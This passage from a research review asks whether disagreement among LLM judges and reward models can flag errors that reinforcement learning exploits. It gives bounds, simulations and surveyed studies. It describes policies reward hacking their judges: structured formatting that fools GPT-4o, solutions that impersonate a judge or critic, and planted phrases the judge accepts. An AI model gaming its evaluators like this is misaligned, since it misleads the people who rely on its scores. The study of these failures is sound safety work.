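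Afrin and Shihab give a short proof of this. Let $h$ be any function of the prompt and response that averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Replace the true quality $q$ by $q + h$, and every judge's error $e_j$ by $e_j - h$. The two changes cancel, so every score stays the same, and so does anything computed from the scores, including any measure of disagreement. But the shared error has changed by $h$, which could be almost anything. Recovering the shared error from the scores therefore requires a gold label or some further assumption about how the judges err.

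A stronger judge is an imperfect substitute for the gold label. If its errors are independent of the panel's, they are indistinguishable from an extra error that the whole panel shares. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, measuring against one noisy reference raised the estimate to as much as 1.63. Such noise does not affect disagreement in the model.

Moya and colleagues prove a similar limit for training itself, assuming a fixed checker that never rejects a correct answer. Everything the training run records, including prompts, responses, verdicts, gradients and the policy's parameters, depends on which responses the checker accepts but not on which of those are correct. So any alarm computed from the record goes off exactly as often when some accepted responses are wrong as when all are correct. Knowing that errors exist doesn't help to locate them either. For any method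 of labelling accepted responses as correct or wrong, and any particular accepted response, the record is consistent with a possible truth under which the method mislabels that response at least half the time.

These results concern guarantees, and they don't imply that inconsistency is useless. Researchers used gold labels to show empirically that inconsistency is linked to error on ordinary responses. The proofs mean that a developer can't confirm from the judges' scores alone that this link still holds after training.

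### How much error selection can find

The shared error would matter less if it stayed at its average of zero. Selection prevents that. Suppose the developer applies best-of-n to the panel's average score, with $K$ responses in place of $n$. Afrin and Shihab bound how much the panel overrates the winner, leaving aside general leniency:

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{r} - q] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the panel's average error if the errors are Gaussian. More generally, the bound holds if the errors have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $v$.

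The proof starts from the fact that the winner's error is at most the largest error among the $K$ responses. For any positive number $\lambda$, the expected largest error is at most $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_k \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda \bar{e}_k}]$, because the exponential of the largest error is one of the terms in the sum. By the tail assumption, each term is at most $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$, so the expected largest error is at most $\frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$. Minimizing over $\lambda$ gives the bound. The proof doesn't require the responses to be independent.

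For the four-judge panel, the bound is 2.02 with 16 responses and 2.86 with 256. Squaring the number of responses multiplies the bound by only 1.41, so it grows slowly, but it never levels off. Adding judges lowers the bound only a little, because the shared part of their error remains. With 16 responses, the bound is 2.35 for one judge and 1.90 for infinitely many.

The actual overstatement is smaller than the bound because a high score partly reflects high quality. If true quality also has variance 1, the best of 16 responses has an average score of about 2.33, of which 1.34 is quality and 0.99 is error. Afrin and Shihab simulated this model with various panel sizes, correlations and numbers of responses, and found that the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

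The theorem covers selection from a fixed policy. It extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and have the same tails, given the search's history so far. Afrin and Shihab note that repeated policy training can break this condition by moving the policy to regions where the judges' calibration fails. Reinforcement learning could therefore produce larger errors than the bound allows.

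### What selection does to disagreement

In the Gaussian model, the differences between the judges' errors are statistically independent of the errors' average. Selecting on the panel's average score therefore doesn't change how much the judges disagree. Disagreement is 0.26 for both a random response and the highest-scoring of a million, however large the latter's error is.

Suppose instead that the policy trains against one member of the panel and the other three only watch. Condition on that judge's error being 2, or two standard deviations. On average, 1.3 of this is shared error, so the other three judges overrate the response by 1.3 as well. The remaining 0.7 is specific to the first judge, and it shows up as disagreement. For an error of size $t$, expected disagreement becomes

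$$\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho) + \frac{J-1}{J^2}(1-\rho)^2(t^2-1),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. With four judges and a correlation of 0.65, this is 0.33 at $t = 2$ and 0.61 at $t = 4$.

In this model, an error of 2 raises disagreement only from 0.26 to 0.33, which is about a third of the standard deviation between responses (0.21). A threshold on disagreement would therefore miss most such errors. Disagreement becomes a useful flag only when the judge used for training is badly wrong in a way that the other judges don't share.

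Theory therefore predicts that training against one judge makes that judge more consistent in its verdicts on wrong answers, but also makes it disagree more with judges outside the reward. Putting all the judges into the reward removes this added disagreement. Zhou's results suggest that, in practice, outside judges may share too much of the error for their disagreement to reveal it. A panel from three model families accepted 55% of the wrong answers a policy had learned to write, even though acceptance required a unanimous vote.

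The Gaussian model gives every response errors of the same typical size, so disagreement in it carries no information about the panel's average error, even before selection. In real panels, such as Kohli's nine judges, disagreement does carry some information, presumably because harder items make both the shared and the judge-specific errors larger. Selection could then raise disagreement. Suppose half the responses are unfamiliar to the judges, and both parts of the error are twice as large on them. Expected disagreement is 0.26 on the familiar half and 1.05 on the unfamiliar half, or 0.66 overall. Selecting for high panel scores favours the unfamiliar half, whose scores vary more, so disagreement among the selected responses rises toward 1.05. Whether disagreement rises, falls or stays the same is therefore partly an empirical question, even when the reward is the panel's average.

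### Three ways for a flag to fail

If a flag gets worse during training, the remedy depends on what went wrong. The most serious possibility is that the flag no longer ranks errors above correct verdicts, which moving the threshold can't fix. For example, a judge might accept wrong answers with probability 0.6 and correct ones with probability 0.9, with a flag that fires if any of four further tries contradicts an acceptance. The flag then catches 87% of wrong acceptances and fires on 34% of correct ones, for an AUROC of 0.76. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.95 and 0.97, the flag catches only 19% of wrong acceptances and fires on 11% of correct ones, and the AUROC drops to 0.54.

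Training can also make a flag's threshold useless even if the flag still ranks wrong answers above correct ones. Suppose the developer can read the judge's probabilities directly and flags any answer for which $2p(1-p)$ exceeds 0.25. At first the wrong answers, with $p = 0.6$, score 0.48 and the correct ones, with $p = 0.9$, score 0.18, so the flag separates them perfectly. After training, the wrong answers, with $p = 0.9$, score 0.18 and the correct ones, with $p = 0.97$, score 0.06. The wrong answers still score higher, but the flag never fires because no score exceeds 0.25. A threshold of 0.1 would separate them again, but the developer would need gold labels on optimized outputs to find it, or even to notice that the old threshold had stopped working.

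The remaining failure needs no change in the flag at all. If recall stays at 60% and false alarms at 20%, as in the earlier example, and a share $w$ of all verdicts is wrong, the error rate among unflagged verdicts is

$$\frac{0.4w}{0.4w + 0.8(1-w)} = \frac{w}{2-w}.$$

This is 5% when 10% of verdicts are wrong, but 67% when 80% are.

Training can raise $w$ even as the reward improves. Moya and colleagues show that the number of correct answers falls whenever accepted answers shift toward wrong ones by enough to outweigh the rise in acceptance. If acceptance goes from 60% to 90% while the wrong share of accepted answers goes from 20% to 50%, correct answers fall from 48% to 45% of the total, but the developer sees only that the reward has improved.

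In Wang's experiments, the size of this problem depended heavily on the judge. After 150 steps of training against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, a half-billion-parameter policy got 9% of held-out problems right, and the judge accepted nearly every answer. About 91% of the judge's verdicts were therefore wrong. Even if the flag kept its 60% recall and 20% false-alarm rate, 83% of the unflagged verdicts would be wrong. The 7-billion-parameter judge did much better against the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. It accepted 78% of held-out answers when 61% were correct, so at least 17% of its verdicts were wrong. If exactly 17% were wrong, the same flag would leave 9% of the unflagged verdicts wrong.

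## Do reward models disagree more on the outputs of an optimized policy?

On average, reward models disagree more on the outputs of an optimized policy, at least when the policy is trained against only one of them. Most of the measurements date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. They are also of limited use for error flagging, which requires disagreement to be higher on the outputs that the training reward model overrates than on the rest. A rise in average disagreement doesn't establish that.

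### The gap that a flag would have to detect

The standard description of overoptimization comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized policies against a proxy, and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model.

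As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With distance defined as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two simple curves fitted the gold score, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gold score relative to the starting policy, $\alpha$ sets how fast it rises, and $\beta$ sets how fast the gains diminish. Both parameters are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates,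 and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, so its effect was much like stopping training early.

More preference data helps too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true quality cannot exceed

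$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and carry no information about any others. If $p = 1$, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises that limit by only 10%. The square-root-of-a-logarithm form also fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion. Past the limit, further optimization raises the proxy score without any information to back it.

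Gao and colleagues discuss several reasons for the gap between proxy and gold, and two of them have different consequences for disagreement. One is the selection of noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a fixed share of every gain in the proxy score is real:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

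If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, 75% of the gain in proxy score is real improvement in quality, however hard the developer selects. The proxy overstates the improvement, but the gold score never falls. As in the Gaussian model of a panel, this kind of noise need not make reward models disagree more.

The fall in the gold score needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues mainly blame the policy's move outside the region that the proxy's training data covered. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. If several reward models extrapolate differently outside that region, their disagreement will rise where the gold score falls, but it may barely rise if they all learned to reward length.

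### Reward models that look alike on ordinary data

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much similar reward models differ in their behavior. They pretrained five copies of T5, an early Google language model, and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, changing only the random seed at both stages. This gave them 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation and summarizing news articles without contradicting them.

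The 25 reward models often disagreed even on outputs from the starting policy, before any optimization. At the largest size, their accuracy on held-out Reddit summaries was similar, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But two models that are each wrong on 29% of pairs could disagree on anywhere from 0% to about 57% of them. When shown two fresh summaries from the starting policy, two of the largest models picked the same one 86% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 78% of the time if they didn't.

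Reward models can disagree even more in their raw scores than in which response they prefer. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), ten reward models trained with the same data and settings gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may be harmless, because the usual training objective depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. A reward model that adds 5 points to every response to a prompt fits the data equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls scores toward zero to make different models' scores comparable. Without a correction like this, a flag based on the spread of scores will partly measure these arbitrary offsets. The fuller version of Afrin and Shihab's disagreement formula includes the offsets as a separate term.

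### Best-of-n widens the gap in proportion

Eisenstein and colleagues next used one reward model to choose the best of $n$ summaries, then scored that choice with the others. Their published averages for the largest models are enough to calculate how much of the gain also appeared in the other models' scores. Gains are measured from the average score of a single random summary.

| Candidates | Gain according to the model that chose | Gain according to models with the same pretraining seed | Gain according to models with other pretraining seeds |
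|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 (90%) | 0.49 (76%) |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.33 (89%) | 1.13 (76%) |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 (89%) | 1.68 (76%) |

As the number of candidates increases, the gap between the reward model that selects the output and models from other pretraining seeds grows from 0.15 to 0.53, so the models disagree more in absolute terms. But the share of the gain that also appears in the other models' scores barely changes. The same is true for the smaller models and for the conversation task, where the share falls by less than four percentage points between the fewest candidates and the most.

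The selection of noise predicts a constant share. It also fits how often two models chose the same summary from a pair. If their scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.76, they would agree 77% of the time, and the measured figure was 78%. Best-of-64 therefore shows little sign of producing outputs on which the usual relationship between the reward models' scores no longer holds. That isn't surprising, since choosing among 64 candidates moves the policy a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats from its starting point.

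In another of their measurements, two of the largest models from different pretraining seeds agreed on the best of two Reddit summaries 78% of the time, but on the best of 64 only 26% of the time. Most of that fall comes from having more candidates to choose from, since two models picking at random would agree 50% of the time with two candidates and under 2% with 64. The models may also be picking different summaries of almost equal quality.

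### Agreement falls during reinforcement learning

Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing against one reward model. Every 2,000 steps, they drew five summaries of each post from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked the five, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On average, it fell during training, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak and when the two models had different pretraining seeds.

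This is direct evidence that reward models agree less about an optimized policy's outputs, but the cause is less clear. The policy may have learned to exploit an error specific to the reward model it was trained against, which the other models don't share. If the average includes all 25 models, this can't fully explain the drop, because only 24 of the 300 pairs include that model. Agreement would also have to fall in the other 276 pairs for the average to fall much.

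The watching models may extrapolate differently on unfamiliar summaries, but the correlation would also fall if the five summaries became more alike, as often happens when a policy learns to repeat whatever scores well. Suppose two reward models' scores share a component with a variance of 1 across the five summaries, and each model's own error has a variance of 0.3. The correlation between their scores is then 1/1.3, or 0.77. If training makes the summaries more alike and reduces the shared variance to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.45, even though neither model's errors have grown and the models disagree no more than before about the score of any particular summary.

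Rankings also don't show how high the scores are. If every reward model overrates all five summaries by 3 points, the rankings don't change. A useful test of disagreement as an error flag would compare the spread of scores on each summary with a gold label for that summary.

A separate check in the same study used a T5 reward model larger than all the others to score the finished policies. For policies trained against a single 220-million-parameter reward model, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the large model's average score from −0.40 to −1.78, even as the policy got better at its own objective. Comparing the large model's score with that objective would have revealed the overoptimization. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the same change raised the large model's score from 0.79 to 1.73, which gives no sign of overoptimization.

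But the large model had learned from the same preference data as the small ones. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead compared outputs using PaLM 2, a prompted language model that had not seen those data, they found more reward hacking. They conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward model can overestimate a policy.

### How an ensemble can be confidently wrong

Even the five separately pretrained models sometimes rewarded the same flaws, such as overlong summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this happens because a policy in training can move away from the decision boundary, where two responses are about equally good, into a region where every model makes the same mistaken extrapolation. Earlier work had found that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near that boundary but underestimate it far from the training data.

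Disagreement between two reward models can grow and still badly understate their error. Suppose both have learned that longer summaries are better, but one adds 0.9 points per extra hundred words and the other adds 1.1. For a summary 100 words longer than a rival, their scores differ by 0.2 points. At 500 extra words, they score the longer summary 4.5 and 5.5 points higher than the rival, a difference of 1 point. If the extra 400 words made the summary worse, both models are wrong by far more than 1 point.

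The disagreement may not rise if the developer measures it in probabilities rather than scores. Reward models usually convert a score difference into the probability that a human would prefer one response. In the example, the two models' probabilities are 71% and 75% for 100 extra words, and 98.9% and 99.6% for 500. The gap between them shrinks from 4 percentage points to less than 1, even though the disagreement in scores is five times as large for the longer summary. A flag that uses probabilities could therefore fire less often on the same outputs that make a score-based flag fire more often.

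### Uncertainty logged every ten steps

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, tracked uncertainty and error together during training. They used Gao's design with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, on Reddit summaries and conversations with an assistant. They trained the policy for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty to make overoptimization as severe as possible. Every ten steps, they recorded the outputs' proxy score, gold score and uncertainty.

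Their preferred uncertainty estimate needs only one reward model. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a list of numbers, the embedding $e$. The estimate is

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the embeddings of all responses in the reward model's training data, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the scale. $U$ is small for a response that resembles many training examples and large for one that resembles few. For instance, if embeddings had only two numbers, $\lambda$ were 1 and the training data contained 99 responses at (1, 0) and nothing else, $U$ would be $0.1b$ for another response at (1, 0) and $b$ for one at (0, 1).

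On both datasets, this estimate generally rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores grew. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less closely, and on Reddit summaries it did not rise steadily with the gap. Using five such models didn't fix that. Zhang, Ton and colleagues think the smaller models had probably learned the preferences less well.

There may be another reason. The small ensemble did not include the 7-billion-parameter model that the policy was trained to please. In the Gaussian model of a panel, training against one member raises disagreement only through that member's specific error. If the exploited model isn't in the ensemble, the theory predicts that the others' disagreement won't change at all. A developer who wants to detect the exploitation of a particular reward model should therefore compare its scores with those of the others,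 not just compare the others with each other. (This is an inference from the theory, and Zhang, Ton and colleagues did not test it.)

The embedding-based estimate measures how unfamiliar a response is without using a second judgment, so it is not an inconsistency flag. This helps with shared errors, because the estimate can be high even when every reward model would give the same wrong score. But it may also be high for a response that is unfamiliar and good. The researchers saw something like this with a Gaussian process, a different estimate based on the same embeddings. On Reddit summaries, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold scores were still close together.

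Curves over training steps also can't show, for any method, whether uncertainty identifies the overrated outputs within a batch. Average uncertainty and the average gap can both climb over 1,500 steps even if the most uncertain outputs in each batch are no more overrated than the rest. Such a measure could help a developer decide when to stop training, but not which individual verdicts to check.

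*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) assumes that a changing policy inevitably writes responses outside the reward model's training distribution, and that the reward model is highly uncertain about them. The shared exploits found by Eisenstein and colleagues are a reason for caution about the second assumption, because an ensemble's scores can stay close together even when a response is far from the training data.

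### A weak link to error on ordinary summaries

Whether individual disagreements point to individual errors is a separate question, and Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found discouraging evidence on ordinary data. They fine-tuned an ensemble of copies of one pretrained model on human comparisons of summaries, giving each copy a new final layer and a different random half of the data. Using the ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons humans should label next worked no better than choosing at random.

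To find out why, they trained another reward model on the full dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities, so the ensembles' error on every comparison was known. This design avoids counting close calls as errors. If the true probability is 50%, an ensemble that estimates 50% is right.

The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and reached its highest value, 0.36, with 42 members. If both quantities were normally distributed, then in a random pair of comparisons, the one with more disagreement would also have the larger error about 58% of the time with three members and 62% with 42. These rates are close to the weaker AUROCs for LLM judges on ordinary responses.

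Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensemble were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support that suspicion, since models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than models with the same one. But the extra disagreement may not occur on the outputs that the models score wrongly, so showing an improvement would require repeating Gleave and Irving's test on a diverse ensemble.

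The weak correlation is consistent with the rising curves of Zhang, Ton and colleagues. Gleave and Irving compared summaries that no one had optimized against the ensemble, so most were probably similar to its training data and varied little in that similarity. Training a policy for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty produces much larger differences in similarity, which a noisy measure can detect more easily.

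### Attacks that were trained to cause disagreement

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varying only the random seed. On ordinary responses, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. On responses from a policy trained to attack one of the reward models, the correlation was −0.70, so responses with more disagreement tended to have lower gold scores.

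It would be easy to conclude that disagreement becomes a good flag once someone optimizes against the judge. The way the attacks came about rules that out. Writing $R_1$ for the score from the model under attack and $R_2$ for the other model's score, the attacking policy earned

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

whenever $R_1$ was above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and a lower reward otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ was typically greater than 1. The policy was therefore looking for responses that the target liked and the other model disliked.

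This reward steers the policy away from shared errors, which are bad responses that both models score highly. With $\lambda = 1.5$, a bad response that both models score at 3 earns −1.5, while one that the target scores at 1 and the other model at −2 earns 4. The −0.70 figure therefore describes errors that disagreement can detect, because the training selected for disagreement. It does not cover the shared errors that a policy trained only for a high score could exploit.

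The reward also helps to explain why the correlation is so strong. Suppose each model's score is true quality plus its own error, and take $\lambda$ as 1. On ordinary responses, quality cancels out of $R_1 - R_2$, so the difference has no correlation with quality. Now suppose $R_1$ is about the same for all the attacks. Then $R_1 - R_2$ is high when $R_2$ is low, and $R_2$ still contains information about quality. If the second model's errors vary as much as quality does, the difference has a correlation of −0.71 with quality. A contrast like the one Bukharin and colleagues measured can therefore arise even if disagreement is no more informative than the second model's score alone.

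Their comparison with plain overoptimization shows how unusual the attacks were. For this comparison, they trained another policy against the reward model alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They counted a success when the reward model scored the policy's response above another response but the gold model scored it below. The overoptimized policy succeeded on about 8% of prompts, while the attacks succeeded on at least 99%. Under a stricter criterion, which required the gold score to be far below that of ordinary responses, the policy succeeded on less than 3%. The correlation analysis covered only ordinary responses and attacks. It left out the overoptimized policy's outputs, which are the kind a developer would usually be checking for errors.

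## Which of a judge's errors does reinforcement learning find?

The published experiments suggest that reinforcement learning against LLM judges mostly finds errors that the judge repeats, but the evidence is limited. Most researchers recorded how often a policy fooled its judge, not whether the same answer would fool the judge again. Only one of the experiments below reran the judge on a trained policy's outputs and reported how many verdicts changed. For the others, the stability of the errors can only be inferred from how the judge reached its verdicts and how the reward used them.

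### A judge that gave the same wrong grades five times

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes the exception, which began as an accident. Su was training four language models on several mixtures of rewards, and one of the 16 runs went wrong. In that run, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o graded each answer against a reference. After about 400 steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions held out of training, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

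The policy had learned a style, not facts. It wrote longer answers with headers, bullet points, bold type and sections labelled "Key context". On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. (Su doesn't explain why the sample gives 31.3% when the training curve reached 95%.)

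Su then had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times. Between 95% and 97% of them got the same grade every time, although the judge's temperature during training was 0.5, which allows variation. Of the 150 SimpleQA answers, the judge accepted about 40 that were wrong according to the reference check. At most seven or eight answers changed grade across the five runs. Flagging every answer whose grade changed would therefore have caught at most about a fifth of those errors, and only if all the changed answers were among them.

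Su did not repeat the grading on the untrained model's answers, so it isn't known whether training made the judge more consistent. Training did give the judge more opportunities to err. In the same sample, the judge accepted about eight of the untrained model's answers, and only one of those lacked the reference, so anyone calibrating a flag on them would have had a single false acceptance to use.

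A further test suggests where the error came from. Su had GPT-4o restructure each answer with headers and bullets, without changing the answer itself, and then graded the results with the same judge. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. On HotpotQA, the score of the policy that had already found the style fell slightly, from 50.7% to 46.7%. So the judge's weakness for structured answers existed before training, and the policy found a form that triggers it. The headers are still there when the judge reads the answer again, which may be why the wrong grades were so stable. (The rewriting model may also have slipped in some correct facts, which would explain part of the untrained model's gain.)

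### A reward that pays for every vote

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, made repeated judging part of training. Their policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved competition-style maths problems. The judge, the weaker Flash Lite, had no answer key and graded each solution eight times. The reward was the share of votes in the policy's favour. A solution that wins all eight votes earns 1 and one that wins five earns 0.625, so the reward directly favours solutions that the judge accepts consistently, as training is expected to do in theory.

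The paper's main result is that the judge is more reliable when the same policy is also trained to play a critic who argues against each solution, but the runs without a critic are more relevant here. In those runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became a worse guide to correctness. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and by 60% nearly all did. One wrong solution to a counting problem included an imaginary critic who could find no flaws and an imaginary judge who praised the logic.

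The judge's written evaluation shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated the policy's steps instead of checking them. A short evaluation that follows the policy's text probably makes the judge's eight tries differ less. Kenton and colleagues could have checked this from the votes they collected, but they report the average and not the spread on wrong answers.

Because the curve of disagreement against acceptance, $2p(1-p)$, is concave, an average acceptance of $r$ over all solutions limits the average disagreement to at most $2r(1-r)$. This limit is 0.42 at $r = 0.7$ and 0.095 at $r = 0.95$. A policy that pushes this kind of reward close to its maximum must therefore remove most of the judge's inconsistency on its solutions, whichever errors it has found.

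In a blog post on the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that every policy trained directly on the judge's reward learned to exploit it. They hypothesize that strong optimization will exploit any fixed source of reward unless something prevents it. But training doesn't always get that far. Fifteen of Su's 16 runs looked normal. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was the judge in both training and evaluation, and it still agreed with human annotators on 95 of 100 outputs from trained policies. The grading prompt was adapted from SimpleQA's, which has the judge compare answers with a reference, and this leaves less room for error.

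### Fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes

Wang paired two small policies with eight judges in 12 combinations and gave the judges no reference answers. Before training, the judges accepted 16% to 56% of wrong answers across the 12 pairings. Between steps 101 and 150, they accepted 76% to 99% in ten of the pairings. In the other two, the judge was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had been the best at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. It accepted 47% of one policy's wrong answers and 54% of the other's.

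Average accuracy on held-out problems, measured on the policy's most probable answer, rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any pairing. Zhou had seen the same pattern of rising acceptance and flat accuracy in self-play. To test whether the judges were the cause, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy then gained 5.4 points, so the judge's reward had limited its improvement. The half-billion-parameter policy gained only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so the short training recipe may explain its flat accuracy as much as the judges do.

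The solution with the wrong total of 31 pictures contains one bad sum and no trick. An AI agent sorted 220 such wrong answers that the judge had accepted by their first mistake, and Wang read them too. In 127 the plan was wrong, usually because of a missing step or a wrong operation. Another 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a quantity. Length doesn't explain the acceptances either, since the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones in nearly every pairing.

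An untrained model also makes mistakes like these. Before training, the smaller policy gave two wrong answers to a question about a city's population, and a 3-billion-parameter judge scored them 0.15 and 0.32, where the passing score was 0.24. At step 22, the policy gave another wrong answer to the same question, which scored 0.68. In theory, training on a graded reward should produce this kind of increase, but this is one example, and Wang picked it by hand.

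Running the judge a second time would not have changed its verdict, because Wang computed the score from how much more likely the judge was to answer Yes than No. If a developer sampled the judge's replies instead, they would vary only where the two answers were close to equally likely.

Wang's calibration gives a rough idea of how rarely a judge's reply would vary between tries. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, raising the log-odds of Yes by 1 raised the log-odds that the answer was correct by only about 0.11. As the probability of Yes goes from 5% to 95%, its log-odds rise by 5.9, but the log-odds of being correct rise by only 0.65, which is the difference between a 42% and a 58% chance. Most answers probably lie outside such a narrow band, where the judge would give the same reply on nearly every try. For the 1.5-billion-parameter judge the figure was close to 1, so its replies should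 vary on many more answers. If this inference is right, a resampling flag on the strongest judge would hardly have fired even before training, so training could not have reduced its recall much.

A different judge might have flagged more of the errors. Wang took wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted during training and gave them to a Llama judge that had played no part in those runs. Llama accepted the answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter judge's runs about as often as it accepts ordinary wrong answers, or less often. For answers from the two larger judges' runs, its acceptance rate rose above its ordinary false acceptance rate by 7% to 36% of the gap between that rate and 100%. Llama accepts about half of ordinary wrong answers, so it would accept between just over half and about two thirds of these. Its rejections would still expose a fair number of errors, but mainly because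 the policy had not been trained against it.

### The first loophole and the one that replaces it

Lyu and colleagues studied cruder errors, such as a judge accepting a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as the answer to a maths problem. They wanted to predict which of 14 such patterns a policy would exploit first. Their measure, exposure, is

$$\hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern and FPR is the share of 471 test problems on which the judge accepts it. Each training step used 256 responses, so 256 times the exposure is the number of rewarded uses to expect per step at the start.

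The starting policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in the fine-tuning data, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They did 36 main GRPO runs with seven judges, and the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

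A smaller set of runs with two planted patterns shows that reinforcement learning can favor the pattern the policy uses more often over the one the judge accepts more often. In one run, the policy claimed in 2.2% of responses that its advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. The policy asserted in only 0.4% of responses that the answer followed from certain theorems, but the judge accepted that on 90% of problems. The expected number of rewarded uses per step was 3.4 for the first pattern and 0.9 for the second. Use of the first pattern began to rise sharply at step 50.

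At step 70 the second pattern also began to spread quickly, and by step 300 it had replaced the first. At the start, the judge accepted about a fifth of all the policy's responses, so responses with either pattern scored well above their group's average. Once the first pattern filled most groups, only responses with the second pattern, which the judge accepted 90% of the time, still scored well above average.

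In the six runs where a later pattern took over from an earlier one, the judge's acceptance rates between the two take-offs were 68–100% for the later patterns and 39–93% for the earlier ones. A takeover also requires the policy to keep writing the pattern with the higher acceptance rate. In another run with the same two patterns, the second had disappeared from the policy's responses, and it did not replace the first.

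All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved only once or twice in eight tries. A trick that the judge accepts gets about 2.6 times as much advantage on these problems as on easy ones, because fewer of the other answers in its group earn a reward. This fits the result of Egashira and colleagues, whose policies did not exploit a half-reliable fault when they could earn the full reward by answering correctly.

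A string's acceptance rate across problems doesn't show how consistently the judge accepts it on any one problem, so the takeovers may not be selection for steadier errors, even though they look like it. Suppose two judges both have an FPR of 61% on a string. One might accept it every time on 61% of problems and never on the rest, so five tries on any one problem would always agree. The other might accept it with probability 0.61 on every problem, so five tries would disagree 91% of the time.

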